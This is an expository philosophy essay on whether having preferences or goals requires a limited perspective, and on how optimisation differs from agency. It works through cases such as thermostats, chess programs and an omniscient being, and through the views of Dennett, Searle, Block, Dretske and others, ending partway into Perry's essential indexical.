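# Whether preferences and goals require a bounded perspective, and how optimisation relates to agency

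## The question and the ideas it depends on

People describe many things as wanting or aiming at something. A dog wants its dinner, a firm aims at profit, and an engineer may say that a heating system is trying to keep the house warm. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists disagree about which of these descriptions are literally true, and part of their disagreement concerns point of view. A person acts from a particular position, seeing some things and not others, with limited time to think and limited power to change what happens. It is unclear whether something without these limits could have preferences or goals.

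A related question is how optimisation relates to agency. Some processes reliably bring about particular outcomes. People do this, as does evolution and, in a modest way, a ball rolling to the lowest point of a bowl. If all of these count as optimisation, then optimisation alone does not seem to be enough for having goals, and something else must distinguish agents, the things that act, from other optimisers. A limited point of view is one candidate.

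### Six cases

Arguments about these questions tend to turn on a small stock of examples. Six will do for most purposes:

- a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever on the slopes someone puts it;
- a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm;
- a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size even if someone cuts off branches;
- natural selection, which over many generations produces organisms that fit their surroundings;
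- a chess program, which takes in a position and returns a move;
- a being that knows and controls everything, like the God of much traditional theology.

Hardly anyone believes that a ball rolling into a valley prefers the bottom, but thermostats are a harder case. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that some authors class thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that they only behave as if they were. The answer depends largely on the test for agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word "agent" for things that model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and select the one that best advances their goals. A chess program arguably does all of this within the game, but a thermostat doesn't, because it compares nothing. *A Matter of Time* (2026) looks instead for an organisation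 that the system regenerates, that could fail, and that bears on the system's continued existence. A tree comes much closer to meeting this test than a chess program, which does nothing to keep itself going.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning, and treat each as a matter of degree instead of answering the question with a yes or no. A motion-sensitive light switch barely has these capacities. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, has them to a slightly greater degree. Chai and Railton argue that the larva is a different kind of thing from a grain of sand in the current, even if the two follow similar paths, because only the larva uses its own resources and what it detects to get somewhere. People who judge by the path alone will disagree, and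 this disagreement explains much of the conflict between intuitions about the six cases.

### Preference, utility and the related terms

A preference is an ordering of outcomes, acts or propositions as better or worse for some system, or from its point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls preferences subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they rank one thing against another and belong to someone. The entry also points out that statements about what is better impersonally, from nobody's point of view, follow the same logic, so we cannot tell from the mathematics of an ordering whose it is. For example, we can rank the ball's positions by height, lowest first, and the ball will end up at the top of the ranking. This does not show that low positions are better from the ball's point of view, or that the ball has a point of view.

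People have also long disagreed about whether a preference is a pattern of choices or a state of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not adopt his proposal. Under his definition, a chess program that regularly picks one move over another prefers that move, which leaves little to dispute about whether it has preferences. If a preference is a state of mind, the program's moves are at best evidence that it has one.

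A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Every utility function yields a preference ordering, but *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that some orderings have no utility function. For example, someone might be willing to give up any sum of money for the slightest gain in safety, and consider money only when choosing between equally safe options. If safety and money both vary continuously, no utility function can represent that ranking.

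When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory ranks acts by expected utility, an average that weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

Comparing options by expected utility requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order. But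 taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

On one common reading, a limited point of view enters the theory through the figure of 0.6, which measures the walker's own confidence that it will rain. A walker who always knew the weather in advance would carry the umbrella only on wet days and, on the original numbers, would average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. This walker would still rank the three outcomes the same way, so in this example ignorance affects what the walker does but not what the walker prefers.

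A policy is a rule that gives a system's output, or the probability of each possible output, for every history of inputs. (In *General agents contain world models* (2025), the policy also takes a goal as input, so one agent can pursue many goals.) A policy covers even situations that never arise, but it doesn't describe how the system works internally. A chess program that searches ahead could have the same policy as one that looks up each move in an impossibly large table. Whether the two programs would then have the same preferences is disputed.

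Goal-directedness is the degree to which a tendency towards some outcome explains what a system does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) ties it more closely to preference, describing a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A weakness of the first, looser definition is that it could cover even a cup of tea, which tends towards room temperature. *A Matter of Time* objects that if an observer may ascribe agency wherever they can find a favoured end state, the concept no longer distinguishes agents from other things.

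Optimisation is a process that makes outcomes that rank high on some ordering, or that lie in a small target set, more likely than they would otherwise be. The process doesn't have to involve wanting anything. Some researchers measure optimisation by how improbable its results would be without it. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines it in terms of whole physical systems that reach a small target set from many starting states despite disturbances. The ball in its valley is a weak example under that definition. Flint classes the tree as an optimising system too, but not as a goal-directed agent.

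### Two senses of perspective

A "bounded perspective" can belong to the system or to its observer. The system's perspective is the limited standpoint from which it receives information and acts. A thermostat's perspective, if it has one, is one temperature reading and one switch. The observer is whoever decides whether the thermostat is an agent, and the observer's perspective consists of their knowledge, computing power and choice of description.

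Several recent authors argue that whether a system is an agent or has goals depends partly on the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where the observer draws the line between it and its surroundings, and on what the observer counts as its goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Both papers have a precedent in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

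The describer's perspective and that of the thing described can change independently. If an engineer acquired enough computing power to predict every move of a chess program from the state of its circuits, the engineer might no longer need to talk about the program's goals, but the program would search no deeper than before. If the engineer instead moved the program to a faster machine, the program's limits would change while the engineer's stayed the same. So even a sound argument that descriptions in terms of goals depend on the describer does not settle whether a thing with goals needs a limited perspective of its own.

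Spinoza made an argument of each kind in the seventeenth century, both in the appendix to the first part of the *Ethics*. The argument about observers uses the example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a passer-by. People who see a purpose in the event ask what caused the wind, then what caused the storm that brought the wind, and keep asking until they take refuge in the will of God, "the sanctuary of ignorance". Spinoza concluded that purposes in nature are imagined by the people who find them there. The other argument is about God's own situation and is discussed with the claims below.

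### Four ways of being bounded

"Bounded" also covers several kinds of limit that need to be distinguished. The best-known account of limited agents is Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) summarises it as the view that real agents have limited information, computational resources and time, and that one should judge their decisions relative to those limits. Time can be grouped with computation and memory, since a slow thinker with longer to think may do as well as a fast one. A system can also be limited by location, meaning a boundary between it and its surroundings, and by its power to affect things.

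| Case | Location | Information | Computation and memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | One spot on the slope | None; forces push it | None | Rolls downhill |
| Thermostat | A box on the wall, or the whole heating circuit | One temperature | Almost none | One switch |
| Tree | Fairly clear edge | Light, gravity and water where it stands | Slight | Its own growth |
| Natural selection | No clear edge | No foresight | Inherited genes serve as a record | Works only on variants that arise |
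| Chess program | Positions come in, moves go out | Complete, within the game | Far too little to search every line of play | Its own moves only |
| All-knowing, all-controlling being | None, on most accounts | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Limits on information and computation can occur separately. In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules determine where every sequence of moves leads, so a program that misses the best move lacks only computation. A card player with unlimited computing power would lack only information, because the other players' hands are hidden. Natural selection is limited in information and power but has no perspective. A ball is limited in information, computation and power, and it has no perspective either, because it neither receives information nor acts on any. Something can therefore be bounded without having a bounded perspective.

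Some of the bounds are connected, however. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about must use models that fit inside that world. Being located in the world therefore also limits an agent's memory. A bound on information can limit how distinctly things are represented rather than how many are represented. In *The Principles of Philosophy, or the Monadology* (1714), Leibniz held that each of the simple substances that make up the world represents the entire universe but only a small part of it distinctly, much as one city looks different from each direction of approach.

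"Bounded" has another meaning in the technical literature. In *General agents contain world models*, a "bounded agent" is one whose success rate is within a set amount of the best possible, on goals up to a set complexity. This describes how well the agent performs, and any of the four limits could cause the shortfall.

### Three claims

The constitutive claim is that having a bounded perspective is part of what it is to have a preference, so a being without limits could not have preferences. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued for something close to this in *Human Action* (1949). He held that a being acts only out of discontent, and acts repeatedly only because it lacks the power to remove the discontent all at once. An almighty being would have removed it long ago and would have no use for means and ends. Spinoza argued similarly that if God acts for an end, God desires something that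 God lacks.

Both arguments concern acting, but preferring requires less than acting does. People can't choose the result of a lottery, yet they have preferences about it. A being that had already arranged everything to its liking might still prefer that arrangement to the others, and Mises would need a further argument to rule this out. The arguments also mainly concern power. They do little to settle whether a being with perfect knowledge and limited strength could have preferences, so the constitutive claim needs a separate defence for each of the four bounds.

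A coherent description of an unbounded being that prefers something would refute the claim that preference requires a bounded perspective. Leibniz described such a being in the *Monadology*. His God has infinite power, knowledge and will, and finds infinitely many possible universes among the divine ideas. Because only one can exist, God chooses the best. A follower of Mises could answer that "chooses" is a human word that does not apply to such a being, or that the impossibility of two of these universes existing at once is itself a limit. Mises also doubted that a being could be both all-knowing and all-powerful, because if the future is fixed enough for a being to know all of it, no being has the power to change it. If he is right, the sixth case describes no possible being and cannot serve as a counterexample. The ball is not a counterexample either, because the claim is that a bounded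 perspective is necessary for preference, not that having limits is sufficient.

A more modest position, the explanatory claim, is that limits explain why agents have the features they do but are not part of what a preference is. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces rapid learning, the habit of breaking problems into parts and the accumulation of culture to human limits on time, computation and communication. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) makes a similar case with a longer list of limits that includes memory, sensing and the capacity to act.

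These are features of human thinking in general. An example from the literature on preference logic concerns preferences in particular. A drinker is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the drinker may be indifferent between every cup and the next and still prefer the first to the thousandth. The limits of the drinker's palate explain this pattern but not why the drinker has preferences about coffee at all, and the explanatory claim draws the same distinction. A feature that outlasted the limit supposed to explain it would be evidence against the claim. If a chess program kept dividing its problems into parts after receiving unlimited computing power, the reason would have to be something other than a shortage of computation, perhaps its training.

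If the irrelevance claim is true, both of these are false. On this view, a preference is an ordering plus whatever makes that ordering some system's own, and limits determine only how well the system gets what it prefers. The umbrella example fits this view, since better information changed what the walker did but not how the walker ranked the outcomes. A counterexample would be a case in which changing one of the four bounds, with everything else held fixed, creates a preference, removes one or alters its structure. The coffee drinker looks like such a case, but a defender can reply that the drinker had a complete ranking of the thousand cups all along and that a dull palate merely hid it.

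## Purposive machines and the intentional stance, 1943 to 1991

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay, written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The three wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. It had a poor reputation because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if the sinking of a ship could have steered the torpedo that sank it.

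### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified the behaviour of objects by how outputs relate to inputs, ignoring what happens inside the objects. They called behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy for it, and purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal was a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a goal in this sense. A clock was built for a purpose but has no goal, because its hands don't move towards any final position.

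The torpedo steers by negative feedback: the size of its remaining error controls what it does next, and what it does next reduces the error. The essay's own examples are torpedoes and light-seeking machines, but a thermostat is simpler. Suppose someone sets one to 20 degrees in a room at 18 degrees:

1. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends as the temperature changes, so its shape carries information about the room.
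2. The error is the setting minus the reading, here 20 − 18 = 2 degrees.
3. Whenever the error exceeds half a degree, the strip closes a switch and the boiler starts.
4. The boiler warms the room, which bends the strip back and shrinks the error.
5. At 20.5 degrees the switch opens and the boiler stops. The room cools to 19.5 degrees and the cycle begins again.

If someone opens a window, the boiler runs longer but the room stays near 20 degrees. Each step in the loop depends on the present temperature and a setting someone chose earlier, not on the future.

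Whether the thermostat's behaviour counts as purposeful under the 1943 definition depends on where one draws its boundary. The box on the wall doesn't supply the heat, so its behaviour is not active in the required sense, but the behaviour of the whole heating system, including the boiler, qualifies.

Feedback can also go wrong. If a machine chasing a moving light overcorrects, it overshoots, then overcorrects the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something similar in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, their hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues used their theory of machines to suggest that the cerebellum controls feedback in purposeful movement.

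They also argued that how far ahead an animal or machine can predict is limited by the information its receptors supply and by what its internal organisation can do with that information. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it too little information about where things are. In this report's terms, the two limits are bounds on information and on computation. They restrict how well a system pursues its goal, but they are not part of the definition of having one.

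### Taylor, Jonas and the missing goal

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definitions covered almost anything. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, an object that stays still while others move past it is behaving. The definitions also left "correlation" undefined, and in ordinary usage any two things that stand in a mutual relation are correlated. Every process that ends must end in some state, and an observer can call that state the goal. Taylor suspected that people avoid absurd choices of goal only because they tacitly consult human purposes when they decide what a machine is aiming at.

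Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. *The Things We Do*, a book about control in living things, quotes the reply's example of a car chasing a man. Either a human driver or mechanical controls might be steering. Rosenblueth and Wiener saw no reason to analyse the two cases differently. Taylor did, because on his account purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour will help bring it about.

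A related objection is that the object sought may not exist. The 1943 essay described purposeful behaviour as guided by signals from the goal. But a cat may wait beside an empty mousehole, and explorers have searched for cities that nobody ever built. Their behaviour is still purposeful, even though no object exists to send them signals or for them to reach a correlation with.

The usual reply places the goal inside the system. Even for a thermostat, "signals from the goal" is a poor description, because a room at 20 degrees does not yet exist while the room is at 18. The signals come from the room at its current temperature, and the target of 20 comes from the dial. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) makes the same point about people looking for their car keys, who are guided by past experience rather than a future event. The psychologist William Powers (1978) complained that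 cybernetics had failed to describe control "from the behaving system's point of view". An engineer would say that the thermostat controls the room's temperature, but the thermostat detects only the state of its own metal strip. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the room can freeze while the error the thermostat registers stays at zero.

This reply is sound, but it gives up the 1943 method of studying only inputs and outputs. That method cannot always distinguish a cat waiting for a mouse from a cat resting in a favourite spot, so an observer also has to ask what is going on inside the cat. The reply also raises the question of what makes an inner state represent a mouse, or the position of a plastic dial represent 20 degrees.

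Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, published a different criticism in 1953. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A torpedo serves a navy's purposes, and in Jonas's view Wiener and his colleagues had mistaken this for the torpedo having a purpose of its own. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes him as holding that we know purpose is real from our own experience of it, and that no scientific explanation can replace that experience. The 1943 essay did make the kind of claim Jonas objected to, since it called some machines "intrinsically purposeful". If someone turns the thermostat down from 20 degrees to 15, it will keep the room at 15 just as readily, and nothing goes better or worse for the thermostat.

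However, it cannot be disqualified just because someone else set the dial. People did not choose to feel hunger or dislike pain either, and nobody concludes that these desires belong to somebody else. Jonas needed a further condition, and he found it in an organism's need to keep acting to stay in existence. Philosophers of biology later developed that condition at length.

### Dennett's three stances

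Daniel Dennett approached the question from the predictor's point of view. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways for someone playing against a chess computer to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice, and people mostly reserve this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a flooded machine will not run. From the design stance, the player assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do, regardless of what it is made of. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring in this way without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery.

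By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still predict a program's moves from the intentional stance, by assuming that the program is rational and working out its best move given its information and goals. This is quicker than using the design stance but riskier. Both kinds of prediction fail if the machine malfunctions, and an intentional prediction also fails if the machine works properly but plays badly.

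Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the general steps of the intentional stance. We decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In an example from the 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and some cheese at another on the right. We credit the mouse with beliefs about both because it can see them, and with desires to get food and avoid the cat because mice need to do both. We then predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about its brain or its training.

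Dennett attributes to a system belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trick of the light that makes someone see a snake on a barstool. For desires, he starts with basic ones, such as survival, food and the absence of pain. For rationality, he starts with the ideal of an agent that believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and lowers that standard when the system falls short of it.

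In Dennett's scheme, the beliefs we attribute to someone depend on the desires we attribute to him, and vice versa. A man standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. His behaviour alone is therefore not enough to establish what he prefers. Dennett narrowed down the possibilities by relying on the needs of survival and on the assumption that natural selection has designed creatures well.

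This approach handles missing goals easily. Suppose a trainer rewards someone for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If that person is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another, they will press the button under the line that looks longer to them. Dennett pointed out that they would be immune to the illusion if, as a behaviourist might say, the training had produced a disposition to pick whichever picture is in fact longer. To predict their choice correctly, we have to describe the goal as it appears to them. Similarly, we predict what the cat at the empty mousehole will do by crediting it with a belief that there is a mouse.

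### The thermostat again, and Searle's objection

In 1971 Dennett called doubts about whether a computer really has beliefs "misplaced", because the predictions are the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it. He also wrote that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably and voluminously predicts is a believer in the fullest sense.

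On this view a thermostat has about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett immediately took most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of a boiler or of heat. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the train's speed without any internal change. At most it believes that some quantity is too high or too low.

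Dennett then imagined gradually improving the device. The engineer gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December will be cold. It chooses its own fuel and buys from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to connect to a different task without rebuilding it, and its internal states come to be about heat and about this room in particular. Dennett found no point at which real belief begins, and he considered the difference between the thermostat and a person to be one of degree, though an enormous one.

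John Searle, a philosopher known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, thought that this missed a difference in kind. From 1980 onwards he distinguished intrinsic intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. A thirsty person's desire for water would exist even if nobody ever described it, but when we call a dry lawn thirsty, we are only speaking as if it wanted something. Searle argued that if usefulness in prediction made such talk literal, it would be literal of far too many things. He thought the main job of a theory of mind was to distinguish minds from things without them, such as thermostats.

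Dennett's answer to some of these cases was that we must learn something from the intentional stance that we did not know without it. We learn nothing new this way about the lectern in a lecture hall. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs to fit. The same answer applies to the ball in the valley, at least for anyone who knows that things roll downhill.

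Dennett's intentional stance does not exclude thermostats, clams or even lightning, which an electrician described to him as always wanting the best path to the ground. Dennett accepted this. He thought sorting the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat as if they do would be endless work or end in an arbitrary decision.

Searle sorted the candidates on Dennett's list of believers by asking about consciousness and the biology that produces it. People who share his view of consciousness will find the list absurd, while others will ask what intrinsic intentionality adds to the behaviour. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept. Searle's position doesn't make limits essential to preference either. If consciousness is what gives a being real desires, that condition doesn't require the being to be ignorant or weak.

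### Block's look-up table

A more precise objection concerns systems that produce intelligent behaviour by looking up stored answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person for an hour. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The chess program that looks up every move in an impossibly large table raises the same problem for preferences, because the intentional stance works exactly as well for predicting its moves as for predicting those of a program that searches ahead.

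*True Believers* provides material for a reply. Dennett noted that making a system slightly more capable, say by adding ten per cent to the words it must recognise, tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over. Block's machine is an extreme case. If every turn of a conversation allowed only ten sensible remarks, thirty turns would produce 10³⁰ different conversations, too many for any physical device to store one by one. The brain is compact and fast yet copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, so it must represent the world efficiently. Dennett could therefore say that his test looks shallow but is hard to pass, because in practice only systems with a rich internal organisation will pass it.

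That is a good reason to trust the test on actual machines. It doesn't answer Block, who was asking what intelligence is and could use an impossibly large machine as well as a real one. If someone built the table, it would be a believer by Dennett's criterion.

The exchange also bears on whether limits matter to having goals. The table needs almost no computation because its memory is practically unlimited. Real systems have to work things out because they cannot store every answer. If Block is right that working things out is part of having a mind, then limits on memory explain why the minds we know do it. This supports the explanatory claim that limits account for the features agents have, but it doesn't show that a being with unlimited memory could not also work things out.

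### The Martians

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that the intentional stance seems to be a convenience for people who cannot do the physics. Suppose that Martians of vastly superior intelligence could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, much as engineers can predict a thermostat without talking about its beliefs. They could forecast next week's share prices by calculating which ink marks will appear on which pieces of paper. If we are believers only for observers who need the intentional stance, then we are not believers to the Martians, and whether we have minds depends on who is looking.

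Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone and vibrations of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, as could countless other people, and the market would have reacted the same way. A Martian who doesn't see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares doesn't know what the market is responding to.

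He sharpened the point with a contest. A Martian and an Earthling both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn of the wheel, including a moment when the car slows down at a junction five miles away and avoids a collision. To the Martian the Earthling's success looks like magic, because the Earthling knew nothing about any of this. (Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, later built a definition of agency on the same asymmetry between foreseeing an outcome and foreseeing the steps to it.)

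Dennett himself raised a difficulty with the story. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. He concluded that the Martians could fail to apply the intentional stance to us but could not lack it altogether, since they must apply it to themselves when they predict, communicate and theorise.

A listener in Oxford raised another objection, that the Martian could include the Earthling's body in the calculation and so predict the Earthling's prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian still couldn't understand how a creature with so little information had arrived at the truth. This reply is weaker than the original example. A Martian with unlimited computing power could trace how the sounds from the telephone affected the Earthling's brain, and how similar sounds had been associated with arriving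 cars in the past, and would probably find the pattern eventually. The example does show that predicting every event is different from knowing which differences between events matter.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett's reply to Nozick assumes that the pattern exists whether or not anybody needs it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a test for whether a pattern exists. He printed six frames of 900 dots, all from one program that draws five black bars and then adds varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean frame can be sent in far fewer by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so nine wrong dots add only 90 bits. In the noisiest frame, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as describing the bars saves. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett called a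 series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. He held that a pattern exists if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Some arithmetic shows why that last condition matters. In a frame where a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 exceptions at ten bits each would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the frame dot by dot. A code that uses the fact that wrong dots are in the minority needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions. Someone who knew only the first method would wrongly conclude that the frame contains no pattern. By this test, then, whether a pattern exists does not depend on the observer's skill or computing power. It does depend to some extent on the choice of language, since a description that is short in one language may be longer in another, and with only 900 dots a small difference could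 change the result.

Dennett used the Game of Life to move from describing dots to attributing beliefs. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. Some arrangements of cells crawl across the grid, and others destroy whatever runs into them. Mathematicians have proved that one can build a general-purpose computer from such arrangements. A self-copying version would need about 10¹³ cells and, with cells a millimetre wide, a screen about three kilometres across. A computer of this kind could play chess against itself. Anyone who knew how to interpret its patterns could predict its next move by thinking about chess, while the physical stance would require updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

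The Game of Life also exposes a weakness in the compression argument. The starting arrangement and the rule together determine every later state of every cell, so they are already a very short, exact description of the whole history. The chess description can't match this because it leaves out the individual cells. It mainly saves computation, which doesn't matter to an observer with unlimited computing power. Counting bits therefore can't show by itself that such an observer would be missing anything.

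The stockbroker example provides a better argument. Many different arrangements of cells encode the same chess program in the same position, and all lead to the same move. This fact about the Game of Life doesn't depend on who is looking, and an observer with unlimited computing power could check it by running all the arrangements and comparing the results. So the answer to Nozick's challenge is that only limited observers need the intentional pattern to make predictions, but the pattern is there for unlimited observers too.

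### Whether goals must do causal work inside the system

A pattern can be real without causing anything. The shadow of a moving car follows a regular path, but it doesn't push anything along. Fred Dretske thought that if beliefs, desires and goals explain behaviour, then what they are about must make a difference to what happens. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he gave the contrasting example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

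He looked for that difference in learning. Suppose a rat has an inner state that occurs when a light is on, and pressing a bar brings food only then. As the rat learns, the state comes to trigger the pressing because it indicates that the light is on. The metal strip in a thermostat also indicates the temperature and triggers the furnace. But an engineer wired it that way, so what the strip indicates explains what the engineer did and does not give the thermostat reasons of its own.

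Dennett denied that his view implies that beliefs cause nothing. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people there can read it. Changing the sign's meaning will also affect the crowd more than changing its lettering. Experimenters could test these predictions by varying the sign's location, meaning and lettering and measuring the crowds. Dennett held that finding a pattern that supports such predictions is finding a causal power, and that philosophers who deny this have taken their idea of causation from too few examples in physics and chemistry.

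This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs are idle, but a weaker answer to Dretske, who wanted to know what makes a goal belong to the system itself. A thermostat passes Dennett's test as easily as the sign does, since turning the dial changes the temperature of the room. Dretske's condition excludes the thermostat, but it also appears to exclude a newborn animal acting on instinct and a perfect copy of an adult human that came into existence a moment ago. It would also seem to exclude an all-knowing being, which never had to find anything out, so its inner states could not have gained their influence through learning. Of the theories from this period, Dretske's comes closest to making limited information a condition of having goals, though only because it requires learning.

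### The observer's choice and the system's limits

Even if patterns are objective, an observer may have to choose between them. Dennett described two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well for years, with some failures. But they differ on important matters. Brown's theory implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat the event as noise, just as Brown did when she ordered the wrong dish at dinner. Dennett held that there might be no further fact about which theory describes her real beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the view of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared such differences to measuring the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where both readings give the same prediction about whether water will freeze.

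If Dennett is right, some facts about what Ella prefers depend on the observer, and more computing power would not change this. But he gave no real case of two readings that fit someone's behaviour equally well over a long period while disagreeing about something so serious, and he said that for human beings the problem is practically negligible. It would be more pressing for simple systems, where there is less behaviour to use in choosing between rival readings. Researchers have since given the intentional stance several mathematical forms, which make it possible to ask exactly when two readings fit equally well.

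The accounts from this period also have different implications for a system without limits. On the feedback account, such a system might not count as having purposes. A heating controller that knew about every draught and visitor in advance could schedule the boiler perfectly and keep the room at 20 degrees without ever measuring its temperature. Since no signal would correct its behaviour, it would fall outside the class that Rosenblueth and colleagues called teleological, even though it did the job better than a controller that relied on feedback. It seems wrong that a controller should stop having a goal because it has learned more. Negative feedback is better understood as a method that poorly informed systems use to reach their goals than as what it means to have a goal.

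The intentional stance depends less on limits. We attribute beliefs to a system based on its place in the world and its experience to date, so in ordinary cases we must ask what the system is in a position to know. If a being knows everything, we attribute to it a belief in every relevant truth, and we can still predict that it will do whatever best satisfies its desires. Leibniz reasoned about God in this way when he concluded that the actual world is the best one possible. Limits on computation are, if anything, an obstacle, because the stance assumes perfect rationality and works less well the further a system falls short of it.

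Dennett said he would not call an invulnerable entity intelligent if it had no use for observing, predicting or communicating. His only reason was that he could not see what would lead us to use the word. His remarks about the lectern suggest a further argument. If a being has already arranged everything to its liking and will never need to act again, attributing desires to it lets us predict only that nothing will change, which we could have predicted without them.

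## Whether choosing and acting need a first-person viewpoint, 1979 to 2019

Anyone who uses Dennett's intentional stance to predict an all-knowing being assumes that it can act on what it knows. In 1979 the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis published examples of people and gods who know a great deal about the world, in one case everything, but do not know who they are, where they are, or what time it is. Many philosophers concluded that nobody can act without such "self-locating" beliefs. If so, acting requires a first-person viewpoint, even if having preferences does not.

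### The shopper with the torn bag

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised the sugar was coming from his own trolley, and he stopped.

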